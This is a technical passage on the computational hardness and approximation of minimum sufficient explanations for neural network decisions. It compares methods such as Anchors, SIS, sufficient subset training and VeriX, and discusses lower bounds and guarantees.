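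In one example, a model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor is that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same data set also fits this description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. One exactly sufficient, subset-minimal explanation of the pit viper's classification has six features, while the anchor has four. Anchors allows up to 5% of random variations to change the decision, so counterexamples like the toad do not contradict its guarantee. However, they show that we can't compare the size of an anchor directly with that of an exactly sufficient set.

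### Sufficient Input Subsets

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses baseline sufficiency. Its method, Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), replaces missing features with a mask, usually each feature's average value in the data. A set of features is sufficient if the network's score for the masked input stays at or above a chosen threshold.

The method starts with the complete input and repeatedly masks the feature whose loss leaves the highest score. It continues until it has masked every feature, even after the score falls below the threshold, because the score may rise again. It then restores the features in reverse order and stops when the score reaches the threshold. For 784 features, the masking phase takes 784 + 783 + … + 1 = 307,720 runs of the network, which a graphics processor can do in batches.

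Carter and colleagues prove that dropping any single feature from the result brings the score below the threshold. Without the last restored feature, the set scored below the threshold. The method had chosen to mask that feature because doing so left the highest score, so masking any other feature in the set would also bring the score below the threshold. They also prove that the result is the smallest sufficient set among those the method visited. But the method visits only about n of the 2ⁿ possible sets, and without monotonicity, a smaller sufficient set may exist even inside the one it returns.

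If the mask value is 0, SIS also starts by finding an unnecessarily large explanation for the hub network with w = 2. It masks h first, because masking h leaves a score of 2 and masking any pᵢ leaves 1. It later has to restore all 783 of the pᵢ before the score exceeds 1/2. SIS then sets these features aside and searches the rest for another explanation, so in this case it also finds {h}.

Replacing h in the score with relu(h + p₁ − 1) prevents this recovery. The minimum set is then {h, p₁}, but SIS still masks h first and returns all the pᵢ. After it sets those features aside, the search ends because h is useless without p₁. SIS therefore returns 783 features when two would be enough.

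For some simple models, SIS finds a minimum set. Carter and colleagues show that if the score is an increasing function of a weighted sum, the first set SIS returns consists of the features that contribute most, so it is a minimum set. If the score is the maximum of several functions of separate groups of features, and each group is needed in full to reach the threshold, SIS finds every group. It returns the group with the highest score first, which may not be the smallest.

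### Networks that learn to explain themselves

The methods above explain a network after it has been trained. Sufficient subset training (SST) instead trains a network to output its own explanation. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) add a second output that gives each feature a value between 0 and 1. The explanation consists of the features with values of at least 0.5.

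During training, each input passes through the network twice. The first pass produces a decision and an explanation. The second keeps the features in the explanation and replaces all others. Training then minimises

L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card.

- L_pred, the prediction loss, is low when the first decision matches the correct label.
- L_faith, the faithfulness loss, is low when the second pass gives the same decision as the first.
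- L_card, the cardinality loss, is the sum of the feature values in the second output, so it is low when the explanation is small.

λ and ξ weight the last two terms. The replacement can be a fixed reference input, random values, or values from an adversarial attack, which searches for small changes that flip the decision. These correspond to baseline, probabilistic and exact sufficiency, respectively.

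Bassan and colleagues compared SST with Anchors, SIS and gradient search, a method by Fong and Vedaldi that uses gradients to find important image regions. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet). The table gives the average explanation size as a percentage of the input, the percentage of test images on which the explanation withstood an adversarial attack on the other pixels, and the time per explanation in seconds.

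| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0 / 97.5 / 0.11 | 20.9 / 86.5 / 0.8 | 20.3 / 88.9 / 119 |
| SIS | 2.4 / 98.1 / 4.3 | 0.9 / 84.6 / 195 | 0.2 / 77.3 / 262 |
| Gradient search | 40.4 / 97.6 / 1.1 | 60.7 / 92.4 / 14.6 | 79.0 / 90.9 / 267 |
| SST | 1.4 / 99.3 / about 10⁻⁶ | 13.0 / 90.4 / about 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 / 80.9 / about 10⁻⁴ |

SST is by far the fastest because it produces the explanation along with the decision. On MNIST, its sets were also the smallest and the most reliable. On the photographs, SIS returned smaller sets than SST, but they failed more often. Gradient search returned much larger sets that failed less often.

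Training doesn't guarantee that a learned set is sufficient on a new input. On ImageNet, the attack changed the decision for 19% of the test images with the network's own explanation held fixed. A failed attack doesn't prove sufficiency, because a verifier might still find a counterexample.

The comparison does not show how close the sets are to the minimum. The other methods explained ordinary networks, while SST explained networks trained to have small explanations, so the minimum sizes may differ. On MNIST, an SST explanation has about 11 pixels, and the attack could change all the others by up to 0.12. A network that keeps its prediction under this attack on 99% of images may often keep it even with no pixels fixed, in which case the minimum set would be empty. Bassan and colleagues do not prove a bound on how much larger SST's sets can be than the minimum.

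On text, SST's explanations were larger than those of the other methods but were sufficient much more often. The tasks were to judge whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) and how two sentences are logically related (SNLI). All numbers here are percentages, and "masked" and "random" describe how the test replaced the words outside the explanation.

| Method | IMDB size | Sufficient, masked | Sufficient, random | SNLI size | Sufficient, masked | Sufficient, random |
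|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1 | 39.6 | 89.1 | 10.0 | 40.2 | 35.2 |
| SIS | 22.6 | 97.9 | 89.0 | 12.7 | 49.3 | 44.8 |
| SST, trained with masks | 29.0 | 98.1 | – | 39.0 | 95.9 | – |
| SST, trained with random words | 49.7 | – | 95.7 | 53.7 | – | 95.4 |

SST took about a thousandth of a second per text, compared with 15 to 95 seconds for Anchors and SIS. Anchors also exceeded a ten-minute limit on 20% of the film reviews.

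Raising ξ produces smaller sets, but more of them fail. In an MNIST experiment with very low ξ, the explanations settled at half the input. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the threshold of 0.5, which selects about half of the features at the start of training. The text explanations trained with random words are also close to half the input, so their size may partly reflect this starting point rather than what the decisions require. The extra training goals also reduced accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points on ImageNet and by less than one point on the text tasks, though accuracy rose slightly on MNIST.

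Even for a single method, reported sizes vary widely with the set-up. Anchors returned 9% of the pixels of an MNIST digit in this comparison, but 63% (495 of 784) in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. The networks differed, and Anchors selects whole segments of an image instead of single pixels, so the size also depends on how it divides the image.

### Measured distance from the minimum

We can measure how far a method is from the minimum only on networks small enough to solve exactly. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units on 12 small data sets, and computed the minimum set for every input in nine of those data sets. The table compares average sizes, and its last column gives the ratio for a method that always returns all features.

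| Data set | Features | Deletion | Minimum | Ratio | Ratio for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | 8.92 | 1.03 | 1.46 |
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 1.06 | 1.85 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 1.09 | 1.65 |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 6.44 | 1.14 | 3.42 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 7.09 | 1.15 | 1.83 |
| glass2 | 9 | 5.20 | 4.51 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
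| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 1.22 | 2.02 |
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 1.32 | 4.62 |

Deleting features in no special order produced explanations that were, on average, no more than a third larger than the minimum. The paper concludes that subset-minimal explanations are usually only slightly larger than minimum ones. This is true for the networks tested, but those networks left little room for a large gap. On the glass data, even the full input is only 17% larger than the average minimum explanation.

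Averages also don't show how far deletion is from the minimum on the worst decisions. On the hepatitis data, at least one decision has a minimum set of four features, but deletion never returned a set of fewer than six, so its set for that decision was at least 1.5 times the minimum size.

More recent experiments found larger gaps. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* computed minimum sets for additive networks, where a verifier makes this feasible, and compared them with the sets produced by deletion in a fixed order and in VeriX's sensitivity order.

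| Data set | Minimum | Fixed order | Ratio | Sensitivity order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 | 16.58 | 4.1 | 16.27 | 4.1 |
| CREDIT | 3.76 | 12.42 | 3.3 | 3.82 | 1.02 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.59 | 15.60 | 2.8 | 9.45 | 1.7 |

The sensitivity order almost reached the minimum on one data set and made hardly any difference on another. Ranking features by largest possible loss, which solves the problem for additive networks, would always lead deletion to a minimum set. Sensitivity tests only one replacement value per feature, so it can miss a larger loss elsewhere in the feature's range. Verifier timeouts may also explain part of the gap.

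The same paper tried replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. On the CREDIT data, the explanations shrank to 2.67 features on average, below the average minimum of 3.76 for a sufficient explanation, and the verifier confirmed only 31% of them as sufficient. On the HELOC data, they averaged 3.04 features and the verifier confirmed 25%.

Explanations of image networks cannot yet be compared with the exact minimum. In the MNIST experiments of *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, deletion returned 64% of the pixels on average and took less than a minute, but no exact search finished within an hour. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) reports that the hitting-set method often failed to converge on text models. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, from November 2026, brute-force search finished only on the two data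 sets with eight features. On both, the paper's own method for additive models with interactions found explanations close to the minimum size.

For larger networks, we can still put a lower bound on a method's distance from the minimum by comparing it with a method that returns smaller sufficient sets. Lower bounds on the minimum itself, such as those that *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) derives from small contrastive sets, give an upper bound on that distance. On a convolutional network for MNIST, Boumazouza and colleagues obtained explanations averaging 159.8 pixels from VeriX+ alone and 113.5 pixels when VeriX+ started from FAME's result. Both sets of explanations are subset-minimal, but those from VeriX+ alone were on average at least 1.4 times as large as the minimum.

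Unlike VeriX+, FAME alone does not guarantee subset-minimality, but on a convolutional network for traffic signs it returned smaller explanations (322.4 pixels against 338.3) and took about seven seconds rather than three minutes. On a fully connected network for the same signs, VeriX+ alone returned smaller explanations than the two methods combined (313.4 pixels against 332.7).

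## Guarantees that remain possible

It may still be possible to prove that a particular explanation is close to the minimum, even though the hardness theorems rule out an algorithm that comes close for every network and input. Guarantees are also possible for simpler models, for explanations of a model's average behaviour, and for inputs drawn at random.

### A lower bound for one decision

Every exactly sufficient set contains at least one feature from every contrastive set. If we find t contrastive sets that share no features, an explanation needs a different feature for each of them, so the smallest explanation has at least t features. Suppose a method explains a decision with 120 pixels and we know 40 such contrastive sets. No explanation has fewer than 40 pixels, so this one is at most three times as large as necessary.

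Each contrastive set comes with a changed input that flips the decision, so checking the bound takes only 40 runs of the network. The changes must stay within the range that the definition of sufficiency allows. Ordinary adversarial attacks help little at first because they tend to change every pixel slightly, and a set containing every pixel overlaps every other set. We can shrink such a set by restoring pixels to their original values as long as the decision stays flipped.

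The same search can produce an explanation. We find a contrastive set, shrink it, fix its features, and use a verifier to look for another set among the remaining features. We repeat this until the verifier proves that no change to the remaining features can flip the decision. The fixed features are then exactly sufficient. If we found t sets of at most c features each, the explanation has at most c × t features and the minimum is at least t, so the explanation is within a factor of c of the minimum. The example above has forty sets of three pixels. This guarantee does not contradict the hardness theorems, because we learn c only after the search and it can be very large.

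### Bounds on trained networks

In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz run two searches in parallel. One deletes features and gives an upper bound on the minimum. The other looks for contrastive sets of one or two features and gives a lower bound. A feature that can flip the decision alone belongs to every explanation. Every explanation must also contain a vertex cover of the contrastive pairs that include no such feature, so

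minimum ≥ (number of single features) + (size of the smallest vertex cover of the pairs).

With 30 single features and the pairs {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c}, adding the size of a minimum vertex cover of the pairs to the number of single features gives a lower bound of 32, whereas counting disjoint sets gives only 31. The experiments used the greedy factor-2 algorithm for vertex cover, and half the size of the cover it returns is a valid lower bound on the minimum cover.

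A verifier answers each of these questions quickly because all but one or two features are fixed, but there are many questions. An image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels.

Bassan and Katz tested networks with two hidden layers, of 30 and 10 units, on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images. For each data set, they chose the 100 images on which the network was least confident. After an hour, the ratio between the two bounds averaged 1.61 for digits and 1.19 for clothing. Each image's ratio is a proved approximation factor for the network's decision on that image. It holds even if time runs out during deletion, because the remaining set is still sufficient. The ratio can be low even when the explanation is long. Bassan and Katz note that low-confidence images tend to have large explanations, and when the smallest explanation covers most of the image, every explanation is within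 a small factor of it.

They also tried explanations made of whole image regions instead of single pixels. All of these searches finished within the hour, but whole regions include unnecessary pixels. This worsened the proved ratio between the explanation's size and the size of the smallest set of pixels, especially for digits, where it became much worse.

Boumazouza and colleagues produced explanations verified to be sufficient for a larger network, a ResNet that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Their method also uses attacks to find features that must stay in the explanation, and it can add many of these at once. However, the attacks can also change features that the method has already released, so a feature found this way is necessary within the current set but may not be necessary in every explanation. In the hub network, once deletion has released h, each of the other 783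 features is necessary within the current set, although the smallest explanation contains only one feature.

### Where exact solvers stop

The hitting-set method from the section on shallow networks raises a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation until the bound is exact. If we stop the method early, the size of its latest hitting set is still a lower bound. If that set has 60 features and we know an explanation with 90, that explanation is at most 1.5 times as large as the smallest one.

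On larger networks, the method slows down as the list of contrastive sets grows, and the verifier calls get harder towards the end. An attack can usually find counterexamples to the early hitting sets, but to confirm the last one, the verifier must rule out counterexamples across every setting of nearly all the features.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a related method to circuits inside small image networks. The method tests every set of up to three components to find the ones that break the circuit when removed, then computes a smallest hitting set for those. When the test is monotone, the size of this hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any valid circuit. In some runs, greedy deletion found a circuit whose size matched the bound, so it was a minimum circuit. The hitting-set method was the slowest of those tested.

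Exhaustive search was feasible because the networks had few components. Sixty components form 34,220 sets of three, which would take about nine and a half hours to check at one set per second. The pixels of a 784-pixel image form about 80 million such sets, which would take two and a half years.

### When disjoint sets prove too little

Consider a hitting set network with seven features and one hidden unit for each of these sets:

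{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

These sets are the lines of the Fano plane, a geometry with seven points in which every two lines meet in one point. No two of the sets are disjoint, so the disjoint-set bound is only 1, but the true minimum is 3. Each feature belongs to three lines and any two features share a line, so two features hit only five of the seven lines. The set {1,2,3} hits all seven.

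Linear programming gives a better bound. We assign a weight to each contrastive set so that, for every feature, the weights of the sets containing it add up to at most 1. The total weight is then a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation, because an explanation must contain a feature from every contrastive set, and the sets containing any one feature have a combined weight of at most 1. In the Fano plane, every line can have weight 1/3. The total is 7/3, so an explanation needs at least three features, since the number of features is whole.

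This bound can also be lower than the true minimum. If we replace each line with the four points that are not on it, the best total weight is 7/4, which proves that the minimum is at least 2, but the true minimum is still 3. A larger version of this example has 1,023 features and a minimum of 10, and linear programming still proves only that the minimum is at least 2.

### Why short proofs cannot always exist

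No other kind of short proof can always close this gap, unless NP = coNP. We call a proof short if its length is polynomial in the size of the network and a polynomial-time algorithm can check it.

Unless NP equals coNP, some hitting set networks have no explanation with a short proof that its size is within a factor of (1 − ε) ln m of the minimum, where m is the number of hidden units. Dinur and Steurer's theorem on set cover turns satisfiable formulas into networks whose smallest explanation has at most k features, for some number k, and unsatisfiable formulas into networks whose smallest explanation has more than k × (1 − ε) ln m. If every such network had an explanation with a short proof of this kind, the explanation for an unsatisfiable formula would have more than k × (1 − ε) ln m features, so the proof would show that the minimum is above k and hence that the formula is unsatisfiable.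 Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof of unsatisfiability, so NP would equal coNP.

For these networks, the linear-programming bound is close to the best that short proofs can give in general. The size of the greedy algorithm's explanation is always within a factor of 1 + ln m of that bound.

The Σ₂ᵖ-hardness result gives a stronger limit for general networks. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, short proofs cannot always show that an explanation is within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) of the smallest, even if the proof checker can call a verifier. A particular decision may still have a short proof, as the experiments of Bassan and Katz show.

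### Smallest changes that flip a decision

The lower bounds depend on finding small contrastive sets, and finding the smallest one is also hard. According to Artelt and colleagues, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest change that flips a ReLU network's decision within a factor of about ln m, where m is the number of neurons and the change is measured by summing the changes to all features. When features are yes-or-no, each has only one other value, so the padded network from the section on baselines rules out an approximation factor of n^(1−ε), where n is the number of features.

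Artelt and colleagues add a theorem about a common way to search for such changes, which minimises

(squared error of the output) + λ × (size of the change).

They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this minimum within a factor of 2^p(n) for any polynomial p, where n is the size of the model. This holds for additive tree models, nearest-neighbour models and even ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In the proof, the requested output is 0, and the network outputs 0 if the input encodes a satisfying assignment of a formula and at least M otherwise. With 100 yes-or-no features, λ = 1 and M = 10¹⁰, the minimum is at most 100 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 10²⁰ if it isn't.

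The exponential factor comes from the size of M. The number of changed features cannot produce it, because any change that flips the decision alters at most n features, so it is within a factor of n of the smallest. The theorem shows that finding any input with the requested output can be hard, even one far from the original.

Failing to find the smallest contrastive sets weakens a lower bound but does not make it wrong. In the XOR network with 20 variables and 8,000 features per variable, one satisfying assignment gives 8,001 disjoint contrastive sets. One set is {w}, and each of the others contains one feature from every variable whose value has to change. The smallest explanation must therefore have at least 8,001 features. The only hard part of proving this bound is finding the assignment.

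### Linear and additive models

For a linear model with two classes, we can find a smallest explanation by ranking the features by how much each protects the decision. With three or more classes, the explanation must protect the decision against several rival classes, and each may require a different ranking. Finding a smallest explanation is then NP-hard. Suppose there are two rival classes, and releasing feature j reduces the margin over one by aⱼ and over the other by M − aⱼ. We can choose the starting margins so that k features can be released together only if their values aⱼ add up to a given number. Deciding whether k such features exist is a version of the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

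For a model with K classes, we can still find an explanation with at most K − 2 features more than the minimum, provided each feature can vary independently within its own range. We give each feature a value yⱼ between 0 (free) and 1 (held), and require the held features to prevent enough loss against each of the K − 1 rival classes. We then use linear programming to minimize the sum of the yⱼ. Because there are only K − 1 requirements, some optimal solution has at most K − 1 values strictly between 0 and 1. Rounding these up to 1 gives a sufficient set, and each rounding adds less than 1, which gives the K − 2 bound. For a ten-class model with a minimum of 100 pixels, the explanation has at most 108.

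Boumazouza and colleagues face the same problem when they choose which features to release within their method's linear bounds. They use a greedy rule and compare it with an exact solver. In a single round on a fully connected MNIST network, the greedy rule left 448 pixels on average and took 0.35 seconds, while the exact solver left 441 and took 4.4 seconds. The comparison covers only the choice within the linear bounds, so it does not show how far either set of pixels is from the network's true minimum.

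For additive networks with two classes, ranking the features by the largest loss each can cause requires a verifier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* reduces this work by computing only an interval for each loss and narrowing the intervals until no two overlap, which is enough to determine the order. A binary search then finds how many of the top features the explanation needs, with about ten verifier calls for 1,000 features.

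### Explaining a model's average behaviour

Bassan and colleagues prove guarantees for explanations of a whole model rather than a single decision. Let V(S) be the probability that the decision stays the same when the features in S are held fixed, averaged over inputs as in the section on probabilistic explanations. S is a dataset-wide sufficient set if V(S) is at least δ. The contrastive counterpart uses W(S), the average probability that the decision changes when only the features in S are redrawn.

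They prove that if the features are independent, V is supermodular and W is submodular. Supermodular means that a feature's contribution never shrinks as the set grows, and submodular means that the contribution never increases.

For yes-or-no decisions, both properties are explained by a standard decomposition of the output's variance into non-negative weights, one for each group of features. V(S) equals V(∅) plus twice the total weight of the groups contained in S. W(S) is twice the total weight of the groups that share at least one feature with S. For the earlier function (NOT a) OR b, the groups {a}, {b} and {a,b} each have weight 1/16, so holding a alone adds 1/8 to V and holding both features adds 3/8.

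For contrastive sets, the greedy algorithm works for the same reason it does for hitting sets. If k features can reach the threshold δ, then at every step, adding one of them closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k × ln(δ/η) steps, rounded up, W is within η of δ. For δ = 0.3 and η = 0.01, this takes about 3.4 times the minimum number of features, regardless of the network's size.

Bassan and colleagues state an approximation factor of order ln(W(all features) / smallest W of a single feature), and bound it by a constant times ln |D| when the inputs come from a dataset D. The second bound is weak because it assumes that the features are independent within D. If n independent features each take at least two values, all 2ⁿ combinations must occur in D, so ln |D| is at least 0.69n. We can avoid this problem by drawing each feature separately from its column in the dataset and estimating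 W by sampling.

For sufficient sets, they state a factor of order

1/(1 − κ) + ln(V(all features) / smallest V of a single feature).

Here each feature has a ratio, which is its contribution when added last divided by its contribution when added first. The curvature κ is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios. Supermodularity makes every ratio at least 1, so the first term is at most 1. The second term is at most ln 2 because V is never below 1/2 for yes-or-no decisions. The greedy algorithm would then be within a constant factor of the smallest explanation for every such network, which is false.

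The network on which the Anchors search failed is a counterexample. It outputs 1 when a = b or when c₁ to c₇₈₂ are all 1, and again a and b contribute nothing unless both are held. With exact values and δ = 0.9, the greedy algorithm adds all the cᵢ first and returns 784 features instead of two. The proof wrongly treats features that contribute nothing alone as redundant. A weaker guarantee holds, with a factor of about G × ln(1/(2η)), but G, the largest ratio between a feature's last and first contributions, is infinite in this example.

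The paper also states that, for dataset-wide contrastive sets without the independence assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation factor slightly below ln |D| unless every problem in NP can be solved in n^(O(log log n)) steps. The printed reduction starts from a set cover problem, but the network it builds encodes a different problem, because a listed set counts only when the explanation contains all its elements.

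Another construction gives a similar bound even for independent features. Selector features choose one of m listed sets at random, and the network outputs the XOR of the features in that set. If S contains a feature from every listed set, redrawing S changes the decision with probability exactly 1/2. If S contains no feature from one of the sets, the probability is at least 1/(2m²) lower. The smallest S that reaches 1/2 is therefore a minimum hitting set, so approximating it within a factor of (1 − ε) ln m is NP-hard.

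Bassan and colleagues say that no bounded factor is possible for single decisions, in contrast to their own guarantees. This is too strong for sufficient sets, because returning all n features always gives a factor of n. Dataset-wide explanations also need care if we redraw the free features from matching rows of the dataset. A customer number that differs in every row is then a complete explanation on its own, because only the original row matches it.

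### Guarantees for most random inputs

*Provably Efficient, Succinct, and Precise Explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) returns to single decisions but requires small explanations only for most inputs, drawn uniformly at random. Its algorithm follows one path through a decision tree that approximates the model, without building the whole tree. The explanations' size is polynomial in the inverse of the permitted error and in the certificate complexity, which measures how many features exactly sufficient sets need across the model's inputs.

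A simplified version shows how such a guarantee can work. The influence of a feature is the probability that changing it alone flips the output at a random input. We estimate the influences by sampling, hold the most influential feature at its value in our input, and repeat with the remaining features. We stop when 4p(1 − p) falls below a chosen threshold v, where p is the probability that the output is 1 given the held features.

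Let C be the size of the largest minimum set over all inputs. The proof has three steps:

- At any input, the features that can flip the output alone belong to every exactly sufficient set, so there are at most C of them. The influences therefore add up to at most C.
- A function with this C has a decision tree of depth at most C². O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues (2005), in *Every Decision Tree Has an Influential Variable*, proved that some feature then has influence at least 4p(1 − p)/C². Until we stop, this is at least v/C².
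- Holding a feature removes its influence from the total, on average over its two values. The process therefore takes at most C³/v steps on average.

When it stops, the held features keep the decision with an average probability of at least 1 − v/2. With C = 3 and v = 0.1, this means at most 270 features on average and a probability of at least 95%, whether the model has a thousand features or a million. (Sampling errors in the influences increase the bound by a constant factor.)

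This does not contradict the hardness theorem for probabilistic explanations, because that theorem concerns one specially chosen input. In the padded network with 10,072 features and an unsatisfiable formula, a random input almost always gives output 0, so the algorithm stops immediately and returns the empty set. The empty set is a good explanation for nearly all inputs but fails at the all-ones input. Photographs are very different from uniformly random pixels, so a guarantee for random inputs may not apply to the images people want explained.

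### Do the theorems matter for trained networks?

The networks in the hardness proofs encode logical formulas, and nobody has shown that training produces anything like them. On small data sets, the explanations found by deletion were on average no more than a third larger than the smallest possible. Artelt and colleagues write that hardness does not make explanations useless, because heuristics often find good ones. They suggest studying average cases instead of searching for the best explanation.

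Worst-case theorems are not evidence about a particular network. If a bank's model gives explanations that use 50 features, the theorems are no reason to think five would have been enough.

They also provide no reason to think that 50 is close to the minimum. Anyone who claims it is needs an argument that covers the bank's model. It isn't enough that the model was trained on data, since nobody has identified a property of trained networks that excludes the hard cases. Limiting the depth doesn't exclude them either, because they can occur with just one hidden layer. Good averages on other networks don't show that 50 is close to the minimum for this one. On one additive network for breast cancer data, deletion returned sets about four times the minimum size.

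Testing the model's decisions cannot rule out very long explanations. The two versions of the hub network make the same decision on every yes-or-no input, but VeriX returns an explanation with 783 features for one version and a single feature for the other. A supplier could therefore change the length of the explanations without changing any decision.

We can show that an explanation is sufficient by using a verifier, and that it is short enough to read by counting its features. Neither requires a bound on the minimum. The hardness theorems matter when we claim that no other explanation is much shorter. A lower bound, such as the one from the 40 disjoint contrastive sets, can prove that claim for a single decision, wherever the network came from.

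Getting that guarantee for every decision depends on the type of model. Artelt and colleagues point out that some applications can accept a reasonably good explanation, while others may need an optimal one and so cannot use every type of classifier. A linear or additive model would make minimum or nearly minimum explanations feasible to find, but its users would have to check that it predicts well enough for the task.
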